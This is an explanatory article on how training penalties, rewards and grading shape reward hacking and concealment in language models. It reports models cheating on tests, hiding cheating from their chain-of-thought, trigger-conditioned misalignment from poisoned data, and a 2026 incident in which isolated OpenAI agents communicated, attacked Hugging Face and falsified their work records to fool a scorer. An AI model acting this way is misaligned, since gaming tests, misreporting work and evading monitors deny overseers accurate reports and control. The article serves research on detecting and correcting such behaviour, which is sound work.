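In one experiment, researchers wrote thousands of recipes, including a poisonous ingredient only when the dish contained fish. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, then asked it questions unrelated to cooking. The model never gave a harmful or otherwise misaligned answer when a user mentioned feeling bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When asked how to make a quick buck, it gave no misaligned answers unless the question specified the maritime industry, in which case 4.3% were misaligned.

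Another experiment trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions at most 0.4% of the time. When it was also told to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same formatting instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

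The researchers also tried training on the bad examples first and the good ones afterwards, which is closer to what Anthropic did. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. With the code format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, or about 10 out of 2,400. GPT-4o without this training gave none, so some misalignment remained, but this is much weaker evidence than the results for mixed training. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, also left misbehaviour that certain prompts could bring out.

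None of these experiments used penalties. The models learned by imitating examples, and Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale and artificial. The study does show that a model can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a question resembles its bad training examples. This is similar to the rat that learned to stop pressing a lever only while a light was on.

### Penalties on the answer that change the reasoning

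A penalty can also change parts of a response that the evaluator never sees. In *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a group whose mentors included Turner trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on puzzles and penalised only what it wrote after it had finished reasoning.

In the simplest puzzle, the model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector, and it lost points for using the word "detector" in its answer. The word became rare in the answers, as intended. In some runs it also disappeared from the reasoning, which the penalty did not cover.

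This result could have been specific to penalising a single word, so the group also penalised admissions of cheating. They altered a puzzle so that the right answer would fail, and let the model read the program that checked its answers. A second model read the short explanation that accompanied each step and penalised any mention of having read the checking program. It was not shown the first model's reasoning or commands. During training, mentions of reading the program became rarer in both the first model's explanations and its reasoning.

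The model passed in 82.6% of attempts with this penalty and in 93.8% without it. Honest work could not pass, so the pass rate roughly measures how often the model cheated successfully. The penalty prevented about one in eight successful cheats, but in most attempts the model still cheated and gave a false account of its actions. In a single run that lasted four times as long, the pass rate was 87%, and the model mentioned the checking program even less often in its reasoning.

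The researchers suggest two reasons for this spillover. The first is that the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. Suppose a model's tendency to mention a cheat in its answer depends on two weights, one used only for answers and one shared with the reasoning. Its tendency to mention the cheat in its reasoning depends on the shared weight and a third used only for reasoning. If all three start at zero, the model mentions the cheat half the time in its answers and half the time in its reasoning.

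Penalties on the answer lower the answer's own weight and the shared weight equally. Once each has fallen by 3, applying the logistic function to their sum gives a 0.2% chance that the answer mentions the cheat. The lower shared weight also reduces the chance that the reasoning mentions it to 5%, although the reasoning was never penalized and its own weight has not changed.

The second reason is that a model writes its answer after reading its own reasoning. Suppose the answer admits the cheat 90% of the time when the reasoning has mentioned it and 10% of the time otherwise. Reasoning that mentions the cheat then leads to a penalty nine times as often, so training makes such reasoning less likely. This would happen even if separate models wrote the reasoning and the answer.

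The group tried using separate models in the detector puzzle. The word sometimes remained in the reasoning, but results varied greatly between runs. This fits the idea that shared weights cause only part of the spillover.

Several commenters on the note doubted that the effect would be as strong in larger models. A small model may hardly distinguish its reasoning from its answer, whereas a model with more training in reasoning may treat them as different kinds of text. The cheat was also so easy that the model barely needed to think about it. A model that has to work out a complicated exploit in writing can't carry it out if it leaves the exploit out of its reasoning. The group agreed with many of these caveats and had not yet tested other models.

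Rewarding one part of a model's output can also change other parts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes models that learned stock phrases and formats because a trained grader scored them highly. Similar repeated patterns appeared in the models' reasoning, which most such graders do not score.

Golechha and colleagues found a related effect from a penalty that did not target cheating. Trainers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities for each token move away from the original ones. When this penalty was stronger, the larger Olmo model still learned to exploit the tests, but more of its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

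One possible explanation is that this penalty is smaller for honest-sounding reasoning. For each token, the stronger version subtracted 0.02 times the logarithm of the factor by which the token's probability had risen. If the model wrote 300 tokens of reasoning about an exploit and each was twice as probable as before, the penalty would be 0.02 × 300 × ln 2, or about 4.2, which is more than the four points for passing the tests. If the exploit itself took only 20 such tokens, its penalty would be about 0.28, so the model could gain by using the exploit while keeping its usual style of reasoning. The researchers didn't test this explanation. On their other tests, they saw less misbehaviour when the reasoning was unfaithful.

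Rogero also reports that when trainers build a monitor of a model's reasoning into the training signal, the model can learn to obscure that reasoning while it continues to cheat.

### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

For this reason, some developers try to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning during training. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had sometimes failed.

Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases. A different error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also visible to graders, apparently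 because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

Redwood Research estimated that someone could have noticed the 8% error with a few hours of work. If someone had inspected 100 random examples of what the graders received, the chance of missing it would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error.

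The post also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning away from graders. OpenAI later built a system that automatically detects when graders have access to a model's reasoning, ran it on past training, and found that this had happened with several released models too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader evaluated 1.5% of attempts.

Training puts no direct pressure on a model's reasoning if the grader can see it but gives the same score whatever it contains. OpenAI therefore investigated whether access to the reasoning had changed the scores and whether the models had become harder to monitor, and found no clear effect of either kind. Its measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and again found no effect on this measure.

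Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the accidental grading would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect, but not a small one. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of attempts even if neither saw the reasoning, so OpenAI's comparison could have missed a grader whose scores changed in 1% of cases because it read the reasoning.

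A small effect could matter if it fell on a rare kind of statement. Redwood Research imagines a case in which a model's reasoning mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this would mean 15 penalties per million attempts (the review gives a figure ten times as high). The training run might be large enough for the model to learn from even these few penalties to stop mentioning the goal. The rest of its reasoning would look the same, so its monitorability score wouldn't change.

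The reviewer put the probability that the training had suppressed statements of this kind at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, an attempt to do harm would probably still show in the model's reasoning. The suppression would mainly hide evidence of goals the model was not acting on.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, and several properties of the reasoning did not change after various amounts of training. In all but one of these experiments, the pressure affected more samples than it had in any released model. The results are useful evidence about the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but rare admissions of bad intentions might change at a different rate. Readers must also take some of OpenAI's claims on trust, and the review says the published evidence would not convince someone who suspected the company of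 reporting selectively.

Redwood Research was less reassured about Anthropic, where the exposure was larger, and said this exposure significantly reduced confidence in Mythos Preview's reasoning. Still, one of its researchers guessed that these accidents were not the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's do. He suspected that the models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers, so training on the answers affects both. If he is right, spillover has affected Claude's reasoning more than direct exposure has. He is an informed outsider, and the small experiments with Qwen3-4B can't confirm his guess.

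### Penalties on known exploits

Trainers can also penalise a model's actions without using its reasoning. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team trained a coding model with a monitor that read the record of each attempt, including the commands the model ran, the files it opened and the websites it visited. The monitor checked the record against a list of known exploits, such as finding the published fix for a bug. When it found a match, the trainers reduced the reward.

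The team had already removed many opportunities to cheat from the training tasks. In an earlier check of the model's behaviour, attempts involving most kinds of suspicious conduct passed less often than attempts overall. For example, attempts that tampered with the testing machinery passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% of all attempts. Models may try such things mainly when they are already failing, so this doesn't prove that tampering made failure more likely. The exception was retrieving existing solutions, which occurred in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those passed, so training would have tended to reinforce it.

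The next table shows how the models trained with and without the penalty performed on three sets of programming tasks. All figures are percentages of attempts, and the last column is the total for both kinds of pass.

| Tasks | Flagged by the monitor | Passed and flagged | Passed and not flagged | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.5 → 2.1 | 41.4 → 0.7 | 36.5 → 65.0 | 77.8 → 65.7 |
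| SWE-bench Multilingual | 31.2 → 1.6 | 23.8 → 0.8 | 50.7 → 66.3 | 74.5 → 67.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 30.6 → 0.2 | 20.6 → 0.1 | 33.4 → 50.3 | 54.0 → 50.4 |

On average, the penalty reduced flagged attempts from 37.8% to 1.3% and raised unflagged passes from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so an engineer who looked only at test results would have thought the penalty made the model worse.

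This is the strongest evidence here that penalties can correct behaviour. The model passed many more tests without triggering the monitor, so it didn't just stop cheating and fail instead. But the same monitor supplied both the penalties and the measurements. If the model had switched to exploits that weren't on the list, those would also have counted as unflagged passes.

The team tried to guard against this by updating the list during training. After each interval, another program searched recent attempts for new exploits, focusing on those that had passed or had triggered the monitor, and the team added any that recurred. The team considers these updates important because a model may discover new exploits as it improves. Rogero concludes that penalties on specific patterns reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Someone would have to check the unflagged passes independently to learn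 how much of the improvement is real.

In the work on stock phrases, researchers trained models for tasks such as clinical counselling, both without penalties and with a program that proposed new ones as training went on. Without penalties, the models came to rely on the same few habits, such as starting with "Okay" and ending with a question that offered two options. With the program, one of these habits still spread as fast as it had without penalties until a penalty explicitly covered it. Earlier penalties on other habits had apparently not taught the model to avoid stock responses in general.

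Developers can also remove an exploit instead of penalising it. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in an early training run, a model found leaked solutions in 12.3% of its attempts at one group of coding tasks. These made up 42.8% of the attempts that earned a reward, so training was reinforcing the search for leaks. The developers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files from changes.

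On another set of tasks, the model's reward kept collapsing, and they found that the grader had been too lenient on invalid commands. They made the checks stricter, shortened the attempts, and ended any attempt at its first invalid command with a score of zero. Training then stayed stable for the next hundred steps they report. Because they made these changes together, we can't tell how much the heavier penalty contributed. Invalid commands are good candidates for a penalty because they are easy to detect and hard to disguise.

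### Agents that expected a penalty

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents tried to hide evidence of cheating from a check that OpenAI had never switched on. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into a program through one specified weakness. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Their instructions stated that the agents would fail if they used any other method.

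In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

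Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a general way to produce the answers that the scoring program expected. They could have passed by submitting these answers, but they had read a paper about the test and believed that the program would also examine the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. Many therefore tried to make their cheating look legitimate or to erase the evidence.

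At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their records. About 7% falsified some part of them, though every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The motive stated in the agents' reasoning was to fool the scoring program, not people.

The agents were in much the same position as the agent with an impossible task in the payoff model. That agent gets the highest payoff from concealment over a wide range of fines. The incident adds to the model by showing that the penalty affected the agents' behaviour even though none of them received it in this test, because they chose their actions based on what they expected.

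The agents' instructions stated that other methods would fail, so LaNeave goes too far in an essay about the incident by describing the threat as one the agents had invented. The agents were wrong only about whether anyone would enforce the rule, and that mistake was reasonable.

LaNeave offers two explanations for the cover-up. The agents may have inferred that they could lose their score if evidence of cheating were found, or they may have followed a pattern common in human stories, in which someone does wrong, fears discovery and hides the evidence. To help decide between them, she suggests telling agents exactly what an evaluator can see and what it will penalise. If they then hid less, their beliefs about the evaluator would be part of the cause, but if they hid just as much, concealment would look more like a default.

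The report can't show that penalties in training taught the agents to conceal. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose during training, and the agents' instructions alone might explain it. The investigators also couldn't run new experiments on the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. They had six days on site and relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long records, and they expect that some errors remain.

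The agents tried to disguise their actions but seemed unconcerned that a scoring program might read their reasoning, which hints at an influence from training. The investigators suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning. If so, the agents hid the parts of their work that past evaluators had judged and left the rest exposed. The investigators say they aren't sure, and the agents might instead have learned to assume their reasoning wouldn't be scored by reading about how such tests usually work.

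Rewards may have contributed more than penalties. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had exploited one of the company's internal systems for over two months before the attack, at first to pass messages to one another. OpenAI didn't notice until the system crashed in early July. The company repaired the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero concludes that training had reinforced cooperative cheating. This is plausible if cheating raised the models' scores, but nobody outside OpenAI has compared these models with copies that never had the opportunity to cheat. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour in incidents like this one.

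### What developers do now

According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was still trying to avoid training on its models' reasoning as of August 2026, and it now has the automatic system to catch mistakes. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, Anthropic removed the reasoning from each response before grading the response. Anthropic's assessment of the risks from Mythos Preview relied little on being able to monitor the model's reasoning, so the 8% exposure has a limited effect on that assessment.

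These practices protect the reasoning from direct penalties, but not from spillover. They also don't undo what earlier models learned. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models to imitate the outputs of older ones. If an older model has learned to leave something out of its reasoning, a newer one trained on its outputs may learn to do the same, even if no grader sees the newer model's reasoning.

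## Training signals designed to encourage correction

An agent that honestly reports a failure often gets the same score as one that bluffs and fails, so it has nothing to lose by bluffing. Trainers can change this by scoring an honest report of failure higher than a failed bluff.

### Scoring that allows "I don't know"

Suppose a language model assigns a 10% chance to its best answer being right. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) shows that abstaining is never the model's best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. The paper found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still score "I don't know"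 below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Write p for the model's confidence in its answer and k for the penalty. An answer then earns p − k(1 − p) on average, and "I don't know" still earns 0. Answering is worthwhile when p > k(1 − p), or p > k/(1 + k). If the designer wants answers only when the model is more than t confident, k/(1 + k) has to equal t, which gives

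k = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the worked example in the United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts*.) The next table shows an answer's average score at several thresholds.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer with 80% confidence | Answer with 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
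| 0 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

The same scores would also work as a training signal. Suppose a group of four responses to one question contains one right answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know". If the right answer scores 1 and the other responses score 0, the group's mean is 0.25, so the abstention is 0.25 below the mean, the same as the wrong answers. If each wrong answer scores −3 instead, the mean is −1.25. The abstention is then 1.25 above the mean and each wrong answer is 1.75 below it, so training makes abstaining more likely.

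Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold in the instructions because different uses call for different amounts of caution. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others. When the test does state it, the best rule at every threshold is to answer only when confidence exceeds that threshold. Some exams already do something similar, including India's engineering entrance exam, and the American SAT did in earlier years.

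The case for this scoring so far rests on the arithmetic and the count of benchmarks, not on a training experiment. One likely problem is that a learner gives up too early. An agent that solves a type of problem 30% of the time would average 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8 by trying, so it would learn to abstain. It would then stop producing the successes it needs to improve, which is the hot stove effect. Trainers might avoid this by varying the stated threshold, so that the agent keeps attempting such problems when the threshold is low.

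The penalty can also make cheating more attractive. Suppose an honest attempt has a 60% chance of passing a test and an undetected cheat always passes. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, cheating earns an average of 0.4 points more than an honest attempt. If a failure scores −3 instead, the best honest option is to abstain for 0 points, and cheating earns 1 point more than that. Abstention scoring therefore suits questions whose answers a grader can reliably check, but it could backfire on tasks where an agent can fool the test.

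### Lower fines for those who report

Regulators often rely on firms to report their own breaches of environmental and safety rules. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) added self-reporting to the economic theory of deterrence and found two advantages. The authorities save money because they don't have to detect people who come forward, and people who report bear less risk because their sanction is certain.

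Suppose an offender has a 20% chance of being caught and fined 2, so the expected fine is 0.4. If the authority charges slightly less than 0.4 to anyone who reports their own offence, offenders do better by reporting. Deterrence hardly changes, because the expected fine is almost the same. Self-reporting may also help a trainer, since a training run with few samples can easily miss a rare penalty of 2 but would include the smaller penalty every time the model reports.

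A trainer can also give an admission a positive value. In the payoff model of the coding agent, honest work was worth 0.6 and a concealed violation was worth 0.9 − 0.2f, where f is the fine. With a fine of 2, the concealed violation was worth 0.5. Suppose that honest work on some hard tasks is worth only 0.2, and that the agent can also stop and admit that it can't do the task within the rules. The trainer values this admission at 0.55.

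| Option | Ordinary task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Admission | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Concealed violation, with a fine of 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Concealed violation, with a fine of 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With a fine of 2, the agent works honestly on ordinary tasks and makes an admission on hard ones. If it couldn't make an admission, it would conceal a violation on every hard task, and the trainer would need a fine above 3.5 to stop it, rather than one above 1.75.

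With a fine of 1, concealment is worth 0.7, so an admission worth less than 0.6 won't stop the agent from concealing. An admission worth 0.75 would stop it, but the agent would then make admissions on ordinary tasks too and do no work. Rewarding admissions therefore can't replace detection. The evaluator has to catch enough violations, or fine them heavily enough, to make concealment worth less than ordinary honest work.

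Even in the version that works, the agent has no reason to attempt moderately difficult tasks. If honest work on a task has an expected reward of 0.5, the agent gets more by admitting defeat, even though it would often have succeeded. Lowering the reward for admitting defeat, to 0.51 for example, makes the agent give up on fewer of these tasks but leaves less room for error in the trainer's estimate of the expected reward for concealment.

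### Confessions

The agent in this example has to choose between the admission and the work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward both. After answering, the model receives a new instruction to report on its own conduct. It lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores this confession only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained confessions in this way 25% of the time.

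A model that cheats on a test might receive one point for passing and another for an accurate confession. If its confession concealed the cheating, the model would risk losing the second point without making the first any safer.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but at least some of the counts were wrong. A grader that relied on these counts would have given the letter full marks. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

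OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over these tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of attempts. The share of violations it failed to confess is higher and depends on how often it broke instructions. If it did so in 80% of attempts, it failed to confess about one violation in eighteen, but if it did so in 20%, it failed to confess more than one in five. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake.

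A more demanding experiment used a weak grader, which the model could fool, to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool it with its answers, which scored higher with the weak grader over time but lower with a stronger one. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model reported nearly every violation. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will score well.

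This is encouraging, but it depends on the grader having evidence to check the confession against. A few agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified records of their own work on a small scale, and an agent that did this could support a false confession with false evidence. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept because it used relatively little data and computation to train confessions.

Confessions don't discourage the violation itself, since the model keeps its reward for the answer. If a trainer tried to stop the cheating by taking that reward away whenever the model confessed, each honest confession would reduce its reward, and training would again encourage concealment. The trainer can still use confessions to find faulty tests and repair them before the next round of training.

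### Inoculation prompting

If a model keeps cheating during training, trainers can still try to limit what else it learns from the cheating. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that an exploit is allowed, and leave that instruction out afterwards.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how cheating on tests spreads to other misbehaviour. They compared five additions to the model's instructions, ranging from warnings against cheating to encouragement. Telling the model that it was allowed to cheat reduced the other misbehaviour by roughly 75% to 90%, even though the model still learned to cheat on the tests. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that strict warnings led to far more misbehaviour. Anthropic uses the permissive version when training Claude, as a backstop in case it fails to detect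 cheating.

The proposed explanation is that what a reward reinforces depends on the instructions. If the instructions forbid an exploit but the tests reward it, training reinforces disobedience along with the exploit. A model that has learned to disobey to score well may also disobey in other situations. If the instructions allow the exploit, using it is obedient, so training does not associate it with deception or sabotage.

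Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a simpler explanation. If an instruction already makes the model cheat, training has little left to change. Suppose training raises the model's cheating rate from 5% to 99% of attempts, which increases its log-odds of cheating by about 7.5. If the instruction brings the starting rate to 90%, the increase is only 2.4, and the model's weights change less. They found that instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection, which fits this explanation. However, the correlation was noisy, and some instructions worked on one untuned model without making it cheat first.

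The two explanations can both be partly true. In the discussion *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, one member of the project wrote that they no longer believed the original theory, that the method worked by making the instructions match the reinforced behaviour.

Several groups have found that the method works in the settings they tested. Wichers and colleagues trained models to imitate flawed examples, such as solutions to mathematics problems in which the user's guess was always right. The inoculated models learned less of the flaw than models trained without inoculation, and nearly as much of the skill. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested the method on two small Qwen models in a task with a loophole. The models used the loophole in almost every attempt when the instruction was present and almost never after it was removed.

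In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) provide the most useful independent test of the claim about wider misbehaviour. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and hinted at two ways to exploit them. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation became more willing to deceive users or frame a colleague. Inoculated models also cheated, but scored about the same on these measures as models trained with the exploits removed.

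Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in their replication, but cheating spread only weakly there, so inoculation had less to prevent. This may explain the difference in results, but nobody has shown that it does.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed convinced, defending this view in debates and approving of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of all four runs scoring higher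 than all five others would have been 1 in 126.

The researchers think the documents failed because the model already associated cheating with bad character. Other documents, which linked cheating to a particular style of moral reasoning, did change how the model reasoned after it learned to cheat. In that case, there had been no strong association to overcome. The experiment used only one model and one set of tasks, but it suggests that asking a model what it believes may not show whether a training method worked.

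### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model retains the unwanted behaviour, and a prompt may trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, with an instruction to do so in the prompt. When they gave the same instruction with unrelated questions, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had been trained on another model's lies, and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own. Reinforcement learning is closer to the second case, because the model learns from its own attempts.

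In another experiment, researchers trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten resulting models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers when they had no instruction. But some often did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. These models seem to have linked the persona to the instruction's wording more than to its meaning.

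The successful results are also harder to interpret because a model can learn to associate its behaviour with any fixed instruction that appears throughout training. It may then behave differently without the instruction for reasons unrelated to permission. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, conclude that this effect accounts for part of the measured benefit, though they couldn't determine how much. It probably doesn't account for all of the benefit, since Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant changes to the instructions had a much smaller effect.

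The same process can tie good behaviour to the instruction. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that if every training example includes the instruction, the model never sees the good behaviour without it. In one test, a model had to learn to answer in French from examples that were mostly in French and in capital letters. The researchers repeated the 5% of examples without capitals until these examples made up a quarter of the training, and paired them with varied ordinary instructions. The other examples kept the inoculating instruction.

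Across six such tests, the models kept more of the good behaviour and showed less of the bad than with ordinary inoculation. When flawed examples got into the clean set, the unwanted behaviour increased substantially, but clean examples left among the flawed ones did little harm. A trainer who isn't sure about an example should therefore inoculate it. These tests used imitation, so how well the method works when a model learns from rewards is not yet known.

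Trainers also have to know which behaviour to name, sometimes in great detail. Jose (2026), in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, found that simple instructions did not cleanly reduce misbehaviour for a set of realistic exploits. The only instruction that eventually worked was based heavily on the prompt that had generated the examples. A trainer who discovers an exploit during a run wouldn't have such a prompt.

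Inoculation can suppress a fault without teaching the model the correct behavior. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models that agree with users' false claims about greatest common divisors. Correcting this fault requires a model to reject the claim and give the right number, which inoculation rarely achieved. Likewise, a coding model that is given permission to exploit a test and always does so gets no practice at repairing the program.

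### Repairing the test

Repairing the test removes the exploit, so the agent can pass only by doing the work. In the payoff model, the concealed violation is no longer an option, so the designer doesn't have to make it worth less than honest work.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, summarises two results from Anthropic's study. Wider misbehaviour still developed when the researchers removed examples of cheating from the training data, but not when they made sure that no exploit would work. Mowshowitz thinks the examples left after the removal still contained enough evidence of the cheating to cause the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny's models, trained on repaired tests, also showed no such rise in misbehaviour.

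Partial repairs also help. In Anthropic's study, the effect was roughly half as large when exploits worked only half the time. A company with thousands of training tasks can therefore expect some benefit from each group it repairs.

But someone has to find the exploits first. If a set of tasks contains 20 exploits and its designers have a 90% chance of finding each one, they have a 12% chance of finding them all and miss two on average. Those two can have a large effect on training, since an attempt gets an especially strong reward when it is the only one to pass. As models become more capable, they may also find exploits that the task designers can't. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay expects repair to fail for this reason once models surpass people at programming.

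An untested proposal would reward the model for helping to find exploits in its tests. During training, the model could report a test as faulty instead of taking it. It would have to explain the exploit and submit two nearly identical programs that both fail to solve the task, one of which passes the test by using the exploit. Other models would check the report, and a person would confirm it and have the test repaired. A confirmed report might earn 1.1 points, compared with 1 for passing the test.

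The bonus has to compensate for mistakes by the checkers. If they reject one true report in ten and a rejected report earns nothing, reporting averages 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, slightly less than an undetected cheat earns. The proposal would reduce this loss by letting the model attempt the task after a rejected report. It would also include some tests known to be secure, to catch models that report everything. Even if this works, the model would get a lot of practice at finding exploits, a skill that a less honest user could misuse.

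Repair and inoculation have different weaknesses, so trainers can combine them, using permission to limit the damage from exploits that nobody found. In Mowshowitz's account of the debate over the study, Oliver Habryka objects that trainers can't tell a model that cheating is fine on a crucial task. A researcher at OpenAI replies that crucial tasks should have another means of verification. That is a reasonable goal, but if an agent can fool its operators, they may not know which tasks meet it.

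### Paying for mistakes

A reward for correcting mistakes can give a learner a reason to make them. For example, a pupil graded on how many errors he removes between the first draft and the second can raise his mark by deliberately putting errors in the first.

Suppose a coding agent gets 1 point for a working program and 0.5 for each of its own bugs it fixes. It earns 1 point if it writes the program correctly the first time, but 2 if it plants two bugs and fixes both, and it can earn more by planting and fixing more. When one score covers every step of an attempt, training reinforces planting the bugs as well as fixing them.

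The incentive to plant mistakes and then correct them is weaker in ordinary conversations, where trainers often score only the latest response. A model may then get a reward for correcting an earlier mistake, but that reward doesn't reinforce the response that contained the mistake. The model would learn to plant mistakes only if some other part of the training connected the reward to the earlier response.

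One possibility is training in which a model writes some of the conversations for its own next round. Imagine two tendencies in such a model. One gives a right answer straight away and always scores 1. The other makes small mistakes and corrects any it sees. It scores 0.8 on a clean conversation and c on one that already contains a mistake. If a share e of the conversations contain mistakes, the second tendency scores higher on average when

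0.8(1 − e) + ce > 1, or e > 0.2/(c − 0.8)

If a correction scores 1.2, the second tendency gains an advantage only when more than half of the conversations contain mistakes, but if a correction scores 2, one in six is enough. The second tendency also adds mistakes to the next round of conversations, so any advantage it gains can grow.

This argument, sometimes called mistake seeding, is a hypothesis. No published experiment appears to have shown a language model planting mistakes so that it can correct them. The closest observed case in machine learning is probably the simulated cyclist that rode in circles, undoing its progress and collecting a reward for making it again.

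Scoring the final state removes the incentive to plant faults. If the coding agent gets 1 for a working program and 0 for a broken one, planting and repairing two faults scores the same 1 as writing the program correctly. Any small penalty for extra steps makes planting score lower. An agent that has made a genuine mistake still has a reason to correct it, because doing so raises its score from 0 to 1. In the model with two tendencies, a corrected answer can't score more than a right one, so c is at most 1. The share of conversations with mistakes would then have to exceed 0.2/0.2, or 100%, which is impossible. If trainers want to reward each repair as it happens, they can subtract the same amount when the fault appears, as in potential-based shaping.

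Rewards for reporting also need care, because an agent that writes its own tests can plant exploits in them and be rewarded for reporting them. Rewarding only reports of exploits in other people's tests would prevent this, provided the agent can't alter those tests. Confessions avoid the problem because the grader scores their accuracy, so a model that accurately reports following every instruction can earn as much reward as one that cheated and admitted it.
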